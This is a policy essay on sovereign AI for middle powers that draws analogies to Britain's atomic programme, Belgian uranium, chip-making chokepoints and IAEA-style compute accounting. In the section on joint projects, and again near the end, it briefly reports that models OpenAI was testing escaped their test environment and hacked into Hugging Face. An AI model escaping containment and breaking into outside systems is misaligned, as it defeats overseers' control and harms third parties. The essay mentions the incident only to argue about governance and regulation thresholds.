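- Westphalian sovereignty means keeping outsiders out of a country's own decisions. South Korean work on national models gained urgency after OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between Korea and Japan.
- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which France seeks partly through AI partnerships with India and the United Arab Emirates.

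A sovereign model can serve other purposes without giving its country a seat at the table. A Korean model doesn't need to be near the frontier to describe Dokdo as Korean territory. Singapore's SEA-LION models reportedly beat leading corporate models on Indonesian languages. Both may be worth having, but neither gives Washington much reason to change its policy.

Companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models, and Yew and colleagues worry that this lets the sellers decide what "sovereign" means. A country can also host AI compute without controlling it. Britain hosts about 4 percent of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through their own management software. If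 those companies or their governments restricted access, Britain could lose the use of servers on its own territory.

### The price of reaching the frontier

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for a frontier model that is neither American nor Chinese. Its 29 contributors include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, and Sophia Hatz, who reviewed the literature on the nuclear analogy. They put the American share of world AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent. By their count, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 combined.

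They also project what the leading developer will have to spend on hardware and training:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading compute cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

A programme costs much more than one training run, because the developer also has to pay for ongoing research and the next model. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that an allied project to match the Americans would cost about $500 billion over four years. It would need around three million Nvidia Blackwell chips, and he expects every six months of delay to add roughly $100 billion. He says these figures are an educated guess. The project would average $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies together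 expected to spend on capital projects in 2026.

Britain's bomb was cheap by comparison. The £30–40 million enrichment plant that divided ministers in 1946 would have taken less than 0.1% of national income a year, a share worth roughly £2 billion a year today. The whole weapons programme cost more than this one plant. But if Britain paid a tenth of Leicht's $500 billion, its annual bill would be more than four times that £2 billion.

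The position on talent looks better. Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. They hope that a well-funded project could bring many of them back. However, the figure includes people who left long ago and have careers in California, so it is an upper limit on how many might return.

Leicht describes a problem that William Penney never faced. AI agents that write code now do much of the work inside frontier labs, and the best of them are American. A European lab staffed by top researchers returning home would work more slowly than its competitors if Washington or the companies denied it those tools. He suggests negotiating temporary access and using it to build a replacement as fast as possible.

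Energy is also a problem. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that no European site can power a frontier training run, or is on course to do so soon. Distributed training, in which data centres in different places train the same model, could spread the load across several countries. But nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive new techniques at the scale of the largest models, and spreading the work doesn't add chips. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey put Europe's working AI compute at about a tenth of America's and expect a substantial gap to remain through 2030.

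### National models in late 2026

The British effort closest to a sovereign frontier model is Lumen Sovereign, from the start-up Cosine. In June 2026 Cosine announced a coalition of 13 organisations, including BAE Systems, BT, HSBC and the Alan Turing Institute, to help design it. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the members signed memoranda of understanding. They want a model that can handle secret or sensitive work on their own premises, with no outside connection.

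Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) describes a cheap way to make a big model. The company takes a proven mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, then enlarges it and continues training. The planned intermediate version has a trillion parameters, with about 49 billion active at a time.

The budget is 500,000 hours of work by Nvidia GH200 chips. Isambard-AI, the British supercomputer that Cosine is using, has 5,400 of these chips (NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*), so the whole machine could do the work in less than four days. A GH200 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so even at full speed the budget comes to around 2 × 10^24 operations. This is about 2 percent of the 10^26 that California law uses as its threshold for a frontier model, not counting any training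 that went into the starting model.

Cosine promises "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure", but it trains the model in Britain on American chips. In June the company was aiming to deliver the model in late 2026. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* still calls it "planned", with early access for coalition members in the last quarter of 2026 and a commercial launch in the first quarter of 2027. There are no public results to judge it by.

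British public money is spread over many projects:

- The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* of 2025 committed up to £2 billion to public compute by 2030.
- The UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million to invest in start-ups, and also offers them up to a million GPU-hours.
- A plan for AI sovereignty in September 2026 came to £1.1 billion, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*.

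These sums may overlap, and none is on the scale of a frontier programme. In December the government announced the first two contracts under a scheme to buy research from British AI companies. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026) reports that one is for AI that works in difficult frontline conditions and the other is for making models cheaper to run. In an open letter in September, technology executives had called for £20 billion and warned that Britain risked losing resilience and influence (Woollacott, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, 2026).

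Other countries have been trying for longer. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney points out that France, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have all invested billions in domestic AI, but none had produced a model comparable to the leading American or Chinese ones by mid-2026. This was still true in December.

South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, and Mistral in France has shown that a company can get fairly close to the leaders while spending much less. Leicht describes Mistral and Canada's Cohere as fast followers, which copy the most successful methods cheaply, partly through distillation. Canada's government has emphasized domestic computing infrastructure, which it presents as the way to stay competitive. Japan, despite its spending, appears in the Oxford proposals mainly as a possible partner in someone else's consortium.

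### Why a model ages faster than a bomb

An AI developer has to keep meeting new technical standards, whereas Britain did not have to after its hydrogen bomb tests. In the projections above, the cost of the leading training run rises thirteenfold between 2025 and 2028. Leicht complains in *Import Imperatives* that even the most ambitious middle-power projects promise only to match the computing capacity America had a year earlier. A country that paid to reach the frontier once would stay there for a few months, then have to decide whether to pay again.

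Some researchers hope for a way round the spending race. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) reports that the Turing Institute's security centre expects future breakthroughs to come from combinations of techniques and specialised models rather than from scale alone. Leicht replies that looking for new methods also takes a lot of compute, and that any method that works will need large infrastructure before it matters strategically. The big labs have also introduced several new approaches without losing their lead. His argument seems right for general-purpose models but is weaker for specialised ones, where a small team with unusual data might do well.

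A second-best model also differs from a second-best arsenal because AI models often have to beat other models. A British bomb could destroy a city even if the Americans and Russians had better bombs. Leicht argues that companies with inferior AI may lose customers to those with better systems, that governments could be overwhelmed by AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings, and that defenders need tools as good as their attackers'.

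But he was less certain in the June interview. If a European company discovers a new material a few months after an American one, and both then need two years to bring a product to market, the delay may hardly matter. He thinks short leads will count for more as factories and research become more automated.

There is some doubt about the need for the best model even in cyber defence, where it looks most urgent. Woodward and Rogoyski point out in their white paper that the AI-assisted attacks documented so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. For now, they conclude, a pound spent on fixing these basics protects critical infrastructure better than a pound spent on training an advanced model (University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026)).

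### Build together or import

No serious participant in this debate thinks one middle power can sustain a frontier programme alone. Abecassis and colleagues say it would take something like a wartime economy. They think a group could do it, because training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can share the cost of one training run while each pays for its own use. They cite the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The Oxford researchers who briefed Parliament in July 2026 named Canada, France, Japan and South Korea as possible partners for Britain.

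The blueprint relies on five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced chips by 2027. That date looks optimistic, because the EU opened its tender for large AI computing centres only in July 2026. Even if all five were built, they would have only about a sixth of the three million chips in Leicht's estimate. Abecassis and colleagues think clever design and a narrower focus can make up for part of the gap, as they did for Mistral and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, but acknowledge that keeping up with a moving frontier would probably need significantly more investment.

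Airbus is not a very reassuring precedent for an AI consortium, because it sells each design for decades and so had time to recover from being late. An AI consortium would have to agree on budgets, sites and staff, then train a model before the design went out of date.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also make a safety argument. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. A customer with guaranteed access to such a model would have no say over how its developer trained or contained it, whereas members of a partnership could decide how to train their own. They accept that this would not automatically make the partnership cautious. The partnership would also leave the American and Chinese labs free to continue as before, so members would still be exposed to accidents elsewhere.

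Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues instead that middle powers should buy frontier AI under long-term, government-backed agreements. He distinguishes three dangers. The first is overcharging, and a country needs to be able to switch between suppliers to guard against it. The second is rationing, when a supplier diverts scarce compute to other uses. A country then needs several sources and some compute of its own, since nobody can stockpile AI capability. The third is a complete cutoff, where a country can only limit the damage, for instance by having secure domestic data centres for its most sensitive work.

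He particularly worries that a government with a few hundred million invested in a national champion will be tempted to wait another year for results, and to make its own agencies use an inferior product. He says French civil servants already start meetings by struggling with an official alternative to Zoom, then give up and use the telephone.

The June order showed a weakness in the import strategy: a contract with Anthropic would not have protected anyone once the Commerce Department had told the company to stop. A week into that episode, Leicht told Reed that if the frontier matters as much as some people fear, and the Americans are as unpredictable as they fear, a joint frontier model is the only realistic answer. But he still thinks it probably won't happen, because no finance ministry wants to borrow for a speculative venture that has no clear customers and that Washington could obstruct.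 His emphasis has changed, but he would still prefer that middle powers supply things the American AI industry needs, with the $500 billion project as a hedge in case that fails.

Others propose cheaper ways to make importing models safer. Woodward and Rogoyski want Britain to run foreign frontier models on local machines, out of reach of a "foreign kill switch", and to negotiate guarantees between governments. Britain could keep the local copies, as it kept Penney's knowledge, but American companies mostly refuse to give up control of their weights.

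The United States Studies Centre wants Australia to press for rules that give trusted allies priority, and to invest in minerals, data centres and specialised data. Australia had already waited two months for the first Mythos model. Its alliance with the United States gives it a hearing, but the June order shows that a hearing can make little difference in an emergency.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with others, or hedging by using AI from several countries. Chatham House is sometimes described as favouring the first. These strategies are compatible with a modest sovereign model but hard to combine with a $500 billion one, which would consume most of the available money.

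### A fallback in a cutoff

The best argument for a sovereign model is that it would keep working if American ones stopped. For this purpose it does not have to be at the frontier, only better than whatever else would still be available, which at present means open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

That alternative has weaknesses. Some open-weight licences forbid military use. The United States has also reportedly considered restricting Chinese models at home, and Woodward and Rogoyski worry that it might ask allies to do the same, which would give one government control over both a country's main supply and its fallback. They also note that an American lab could run out of money. Despite his doubts about champions, Leicht suggests European allies could keep a company like Mistral going as a joint reserve.

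Nobody has tested such a reserve in a real emergency. The June order left older American models available, so no government had to fall back on a national one. A reserve model would also need chips under national control, and Britain's 0.1 percent would not support many hospitals and banks at once. Britain may therefore need compute that foreign companies cannot switch off more urgently than it needs a sovereign model. That compute could run an open-weight model now and a sovereign one later.

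### Skill in judging other people's models

A country might also train a model to understand the technology better. Government testers can inspect every part of a model they own, but with a foreign model they see what the company shows them. The Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge argues that checking AI in public services such as hospitals and welfare offices requires access to the weights, the training data and the logic behind decisions, access that now depends on the vendor's consent. People who have trained a large model should also know better where faults come from.

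Britain's experience suggests that a country doesn't need a sovereign frontier model to get a seat at the table. The AI Security Institute became one of the world's best testers without one. Researchers can also learn a lot from open models. A team at Imperial College London, working with Thomson Reuters, improved existing open models and studied how to stop them losing old skills as they learn new ones, which costs much less than training a model from scratch (Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*).

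Skill doesn't guarantee access, either. According to Kelly, Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September, was the second new model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute.

### Bargaining weight in Washington

The 1958 amendment offered cooperation on atomic weapons to allies that showed "substantial progress", but no American law makes a similar offer for AI. Building an excellent model would therefore not entitle a country to cooperation under any statute, and the commerce secretary could still bar its citizens from the next American model.

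The United States also has less reason to make such an offer. Sharing bomb designs with Britain took no business from American companies, whereas a foreign frontier model would compete with their products. The model would also be outside American control, which Leicht thinks would alarm officials who had judged Fable 5 too dangerous for foreigners. He expects them to ask why they should export the chips for a European equivalent. They could also retaliate on trade, intelligence sharing or Ukraine.

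Washington could thus stop the project before it produced anything to bargain with. American officials couldn't prevent Britain from building plutonium reactors at Windscale with its own engineers and uranium. A European lab that lost its supply of Nvidia chips would have no domestic substitute for years.

Abecassis and colleagues believe that frontier models would give middle powers leverage in future negotiations. No middle power has one, so the claim is untested. Weaker models have not helped much so far. The June order applied to French, Canadian and South Korean citizens like everyone else, even though all three countries have capable developers. Britain got to examine Mythos early by offering skilled testers, and the United Arab Emirates got access by offering money and energy.

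American weapons scientists were interested in Britain's spherical fusion stage, which differed from their own designs. A middle power might have more success by working on something American labs lack, such as a method for making models reliable enough for banks and hospitals, which the blueprint identifies as an unmet need. It could start without matching American spending, but it would have to stop American companies from hiring the researchers or copying the method before it got anything in return.

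## Uranium then, chip-making equipment now

In the late 1940s the United States knew how to make atomic bombs but was short of uranium. The best ore came from Shinkolobwe, a mine in the Belgian Congo that belonged to a private Belgian company, Union Minière du Haut-Katanga. Britain was taking half of each new shipment. Washington therefore needed both Belgium's and Britain's cooperation to get more uranium, though neither got much in return. Several middle powers now hold a comparable position in AI, because their companies make the machines, materials and memory that advanced chips depend on.

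### What Belgium sold in 1944

Paul-Henri Spaak, Belgium's foreign minister, set out the terms of sale in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*, a letter of 26 September 1944. Union Minière's sales company would deliver ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide to the Combined Development Trust, an agency through which the American and British governments bought uranium together. Belgium also gave the two governments first refusal on all other Congo uranium until the company completed the contract and for ten years afterward.

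In return, the buyers promised to help Union Minière get the materials it needed to reopen the mine. They also promised to let Belgium take part "on equitable terms" if they used the ore to produce commercial energy. Belgium could not use the ore for energy without their agreement.

This was a poor bargain for Belgium. It committed its ore for more than a decade in exchange for a share in an industry that did not exist yet. State Department minutes record that General Groves of the Manhattan Project hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years. If he had succeeded, Belgium would have had little left to sell by the time it could look for other buyers.

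The Americans needed the ore. In 1947 they obtained 1,440 tons of uranium concentrates from the Congo, 137 tons from Canada and none from their own territory, according to The Conversation's *The Congo and the Cold War* (2016).

### Britain trades its half

During the war, all the uranium that the American and British governments bought together went to the American bomb programme. Afterwards British officials proposed dividing it equally, arguing that the partners financed the trust equally (State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*). The Americans accepted this temporarily in July 1946. Britain had no plutonium plant yet, so its half piled up. By late 1947 Britain had about 3,200 tons, more than twice what the United States got from the Congo that year.

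American officials wanted to get most of this stockpile out of Britain and to end Britain's right under the Quebec Agreement to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, discussed these aims with two senators in November 1947. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that one of them, Arthur Vandenberg, said he would feel bound to propose conditions on long-term American aid to Britain if Lovett failed. Congress was about to debate the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe. Lovett told the British in December that the Americans had brought the talks forward to keep atomic matters out of that debate, according to the US State Department minutes.

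The British negotiators arrived with orders not to ship "a single pound" of their stockpile. Lovett's testimony to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), describes how they gave way. The Americans argued that nobody in the West would be safe if a shortage of ore held up bomb production. The Canadians, who sat on Britain's side of the table, quietly supported the American case in London. Lovett credits persuasion, but Britain badly needed American aid, which must have weighed on its ministers.

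The two sides settled in January 1948. The modus vivendi was an exchange:

| The United States received | Britain received |
|---|---|
| All Congo production for two years | Technical exchange in nine limited areas |
| 250 tons of ore already on its way to Britain | Enough ore for its current programme |
| Use of Britain's surplus stockpile | A continuing role in joint purchasing |
| An end to the British say over the bomb | Regular talks on atomic matters |

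Lovett told the committee that the information terms seemed "heavily loaded in our favor" and that "We stand to learn more than we give." He had reason to exaggerate, since he was trying to persuade legislators who disliked sharing secrets. But he turned out to be right, because the Americans still withheld information about making plutonium. They also kept control of the timing, since Britain handed over its ore at once while they could decide case by case what to tell Britain in return.

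### The buyer finds other ore

The shortage ended within two years. In December 1949 Carroll Wilson, general manager of the US Atomic Energy Commission, announced that the country could keep making bombs from American ore alone if war cut off supplies from the Congo and Canada. The commission had learned to process the low-grade ores of the Colorado plateau, according to the Otago Daily Times' *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects* (1949). When Britain asked the United States for help with its bomb that year, Britain no longer had a uranium stockpile to offer, and the Americans could have managed without one.

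However, Congo ore was still cheaper than American ore, which should have helped Belgium. In 1951 Belgium asked for more revenue. The buyers replied that "There is no world market for uranium" and that a fair price had to start from the cost of production (State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom*). They had raised the basic price from $1.45 a pound in 1945 to $3.40, and offered an extra $8 million over four years towards a Belgian atomic programme.

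Belgium answered that basing the price on cost made sense only for materials that were plentiful or easy to replace. The Congo ore was neither, and the deposits might be exhausted by the end of the contracts. Union Minière calculated that the Americans were paying $2 to $2.50 a pound more for Colorado ore than for Congo ore (State Department's *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium*). The buyers expected to take about 20 million pounds over the four years, so on the company's figures Congo ore was saving them $40 million to $50 million. Their offer of $8 million was at most a fifth of that. Belgium could not easily hold out for more because it had given the same two buyers first refusal in 1944. The Congolese had no part in the negotiations.

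The Congo still supplied 2,792 of the 3,686 tons that the United States obtained in 1951. But production at Shinkolobwe fell the next year when open-pit mining ended, and new mines opened in Canada, South Africa and the American West. In the year to June 1958, the United States received more than 26,000 tons of uranium oxide, three-quarters of it from American and Canadian mines. It had so much that the Atomic Energy Commission said it was "no longer in the interest of the Government" to expand production (Time's *Atomic Energy*). In 1958 the buyers told Belgium and Union Minière that they would probably not want Congo uranium after 1960.

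Belgium got some technical knowledge in return for its ore. Lay reported in 1953 that the Americans gave supplier countries data on finding and processing uranium because this increased the supply. But the Americans still had not decided whether US law allowed them to honour the 1944 promise about commercial energy. Britain signed a civil nuclear agreement with Belgium in 1955. The preamble acknowledged the benefit of Congo ore to "the free world as a whole" (FCDO's *Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955)).

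### What middle powers make for AI

Many companies help make an advanced AI chip. The most difficult step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, which ordinary lenses absorb, so the machines use exceptionally smooth mirrors instead. Factories coat the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to the light, and repeat the printing and etching for many layers. Another company makes high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.

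The approximate positions in 2025 were as follows:

| Product or step | Main middle-power supplier | Share of the world market |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100 percent |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss (Germany) | 100 percent |
| Photoresist | Several Japanese companies | About 90 percent |
| Machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | About 90 percent |
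| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | About 80 percent |
| Making chips under contract | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 70 percent, and more for the most advanced chips |

As Brookings points out, American companies depend on these suppliers, just as the suppliers' countries depend on American processors, models and cloud services. Some suppliers' positions are safer than others. No company outside the Netherlands sells extreme ultraviolet machines, but the American company Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC has begun producing advanced chips in Arizona, which could reduce Washington's dependence on foreign supply as uranium from the Colorado plateau did.

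### Does AI have a chokepoint?

A chokepoint is a stage of supply so concentrated that whoever controls it can deny the product to others. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no chokepoint. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concludes that it does, based on the number of companies at each stage. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, keeps a list of goods with both civil and nuclear-weapons uses. Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

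Belfield mainly wants to show that governments could monitor frontier AI through its hardware. The count is also relevant to bargaining, but it has two limits. The nuclear list covers equipment that a country might use to make fissile material but leaves out the material itself, which governments held and hardly ever sold. We also cannot tell from the number of manufacturers today how soon another could start.

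The main objection is that companies sell AI chips commercially, by the million, so a government can hardly keep track of every one. Uranium was never an ordinary commodity like this. In 1951, two allied governments bought nearly all of the Congo's output and told the seller how to calculate the price.

This is a good objection to treating chips like plutonium, but it doesn't apply to the machines that make them. ASML sells a few dozen extreme ultraviolet machines a year. Each is about the size of a bus, costs well over $100 million and needs regular servicing by the manufacturer. AI's supply chain therefore has at least one chokepoint, several steps before the chips that most of the argument is about.

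### Who can close it

The Dutch government can refuse ASML an export licence, but it does not have sole control over the company's exports. Under American foreign direct product rules, the Commerce Department can require a licence for goods made abroad with American technology, which Brookings notes include some chip-making equipment. ASML also builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so Washington could stop production as well as sales.

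Washington has used this position to align its allies' export controls on China with its own. From 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld permission to send extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 it restricted exports of some older models. Japan placed export controls on 23 types of chip-making equipment the same year. When the United States extended its own rules to more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted Dutch and Japanese exports because those governments had adopted similar controls. The exemption let both governments keep formal authority over their exports while largely following American policy.

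ASML and Tokyo Electron want to sell machines, and their shareholders would bear the cost of an embargo. Union Minière was also a private company, but Belgium's agreement kept it selling. A Dutch minister who tried to use ASML against the United States would be asking the company to give up sales so that others could have access to AI. ASML's largest customers for these machines include TSMC and Samsung, so an embargo meant to hurt American AI companies would first hit factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

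Taiwan has even less freedom than the Netherlands. It depends on American support against China for its survival, so it can't credibly threaten to stop making Nvidia's chips.

### Tiers and Pax Silica

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies could buy them with few restrictions. Most other countries faced limits on how many they could import, while China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

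The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were all in the top tier. Their factories could explain this, but loyalty to the United States may explain the list equally well, since New Zealand and Norway were also in the top tier and neither is an important supplier of chip-making equipment. Poland and Portugal were in the second tier, though, and both are NATO members.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. American chipmakers, which stood to lose sales, had also objected. Second-tier countries thus escaped the limits without having to offer anything, but first-tier countries lost a written claim to preferential treatment. In June 2026, Dutch and Japanese users lost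 access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

The United States now organises its allies' supply chains through Pax Silica, an initiative covering critical minerals, chips, computing infrastructure and AI models. According to Brookings, it has 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea. The EU joined in late June 2026, after France had at first opposed the idea.

Pax Silica's stated purpose is to make supply chains secure and resilient, and it could help members withstand Chinese pressure, such as over minerals. It is less useful for bargaining with the United States, which convenes the initiative and warned signatories in a draft letter against joining conflicting ones. The Combined Development Trust also put allied supplies under joint management, but Britain paid half the costs and could claim half the ore. Brookings describes no comparable claim to chips or models for Pax Silica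 members.

### How long would the buyer need?

The uranium case fits the rule that a supplier's leverage lasts until the buyer finds a substitute. In 1947 the United States had no ore from its own territory, but by the end of 1949 it could have supplied its bomb programme from Colorado, so a threat to cut off its supply would have been serious for about two years. Belgium could have charged a high price for longer, because the substitute cost more, but not after cheap ore became plentiful in the late 1950s.

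By the same rule, the seller's position looks much stronger in lithography. ASML delivered its first experimental extreme ultraviolet machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in mass production until 2019. A competitor would now know that the method works, and AI might speed up the engineering. But even if the competitor needed only half as long, ASML's position would be safe for six or seven years, a very long time in AI.

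The rule gives only an upper limit, because it ignores what each side could do in the meantime. Chip factories would keep running their existing machines after a Dutch embargo, at least until they needed parts or repairs, so American AI companies might not feel the full effect for months. By contrast, the June order cut off Fable 5's foreign users within hours. Washington could also put licence conditions on advanced chips or impose tariffs, which Brookings expects it to threaten if middle powers try to build independent AI capacity. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so losing access to those chips would hurt Japan despite its strength in photoresist.

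Chip-making equipment therefore gives a supplier little leverage in a sudden crisis, but it is a good basis for a long-term agreement. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) argues that holding a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future it considers. It matters most if AI progresses quickly and the frontier premium, the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives, is large. In that case the United States is able to restrict its best models and has a reason to, but a supplier can make it reluctant to cut off a particular country.

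A Dutch negotiator who learned from Belgium would avoid making a long exclusive commitment in return for a vague promise. It would be better to supply equipment and servicing in stages, with access to models due at each stage.

### Would industrial partnerships add leverage?

Most middle powers have no company like ASML. Leicht's essay "Alliance Engine" offers a broader strategy based on manufacturing. American labs would provide the models, Europe would contribute factory data and industrial expertise, and governments would encourage joint ventures between the two. Europe would also host data centres that American companies struggle to build at home. Leicht expects that each side would need the other too much to exploit it easily, and that allies with factories would "capture a share of AI-driven growth".

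The competition economist Cristina Caffarra attacks Leicht's plan in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She thinks that once a factory ran on an American model, the American company would control the combined system. Europe already depends on American cloud providers, and in her view the plan would bring "more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". She wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and models. She also rejects the term "middle power" for Europe because she thinks it casts Europe as a supplicant.

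Caffarra is right that mutual need at the start does not guarantee a fair division later. Britain's wartime scientists lost their bargaining value once the Americans had learned from them. A German company that shares its production records could lose its bargaining value too, because it can't undo the training once a lab has used them to train a model. Leicht's plan therefore works best where the lab needs a continuous supply of new data or a partner to test its systems on real machines. Caffarra's alternative avoids this problem, but it requires building a full European rival at enormous cost.

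Manufacturers can reduce the risk without waiting for a European rival. Brookings suggests federated training, which trains a shared model on data at each plant without moving the raw records. This prevents a partner from taking the records, but the partner could still take a model trained on them. A manufacturer would also need a contractual right to keep using the trained model, preferably on its own computers.

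## Counting plutonium and counting compute

Belgium's influence over nuclear weapons faded once the Americans found uranium ore elsewhere. Inspection gave states without the bomb a more lasting role. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Most of the 35 countries on its board have no nuclear weapons, and in 2006 the board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council.

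Some of these countries also shaped how inspection works. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would disrupt their nuclear industries or steal commercial secrets. In the late 1960s, researchers at Karlsruhe in West Germany developed a way to measure nuclear material at only a few "strategic points", which avoided most of the disruption to plants. Governments included the idea in the model agreement they negotiated at the IAEA in 1970 and 1971.

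Several proposals would have inspectors count AI compute much as the IAEA counts plutonium. Whether this can work depends mainly on how tightly compute limits what a developer can build.

### How the IAEA keeps its accounts

Safeguards work like an audit:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant that handles it.
2. The plant's operator measures what enters and leaves each accounting area, and counts the stock there, usually once a year.
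3. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports. They also weigh items, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory.
4. They seal the containers they have checked and install cameras, so that they can tell whether anyone has moved the material since.
5. They return often enough to notice a diversion before the state could make a bomb. The agency's goal is about one month for separated plutonium and three months for plutonium still in spent fuel.

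After each stocktaking, the operator calculates the "material unaccounted for":

*opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

The answer is rarely exactly zero, because instruments are imprecise, so the IAEA needs to know how big a discrepancy matters. Its threshold is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so the 8-kilogram threshold is not cautious, but it gives inspectors a fixed target.

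Accounting alone cannot always meet that target. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. That is one reason for the seals and cameras. Accounts also miss anything a state never declared. Iraq secretly worked on enrichment in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. The IAEA later obtained wider powers in states that accepted an Additional Protocol.

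Nuclear material does leave evidence, though. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. IAEA scientists analysed samples from the site and concluded that the country had done so several times.

### Counting operations

The AI equivalent of weighing plutonium is to estimate how many calculations a developer used to train a model:

*training compute ≈ chips × operations per second × utilisation × time*

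Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and utilisation is the share of their maximum speed that they achieve in practice. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 6 × 10^25 operations.

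Two laws already use such totals. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. The model in the example would therefore face the EU's extra duties but would not count as a frontier model under California's law.

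Neither law prohibits large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods.

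| Threshold | Operations | Time for the 20,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, monitoring | 10^22 | 21 minutes |
| Draft treaty, ban | 10^24 | 35 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 14 days |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 145 days |

California's threshold of 10^26 operations misses many models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Vladimir Nesov points out, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, that this is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more.

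Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left July's Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported that threshold as a starting point for SB 53 but has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do.

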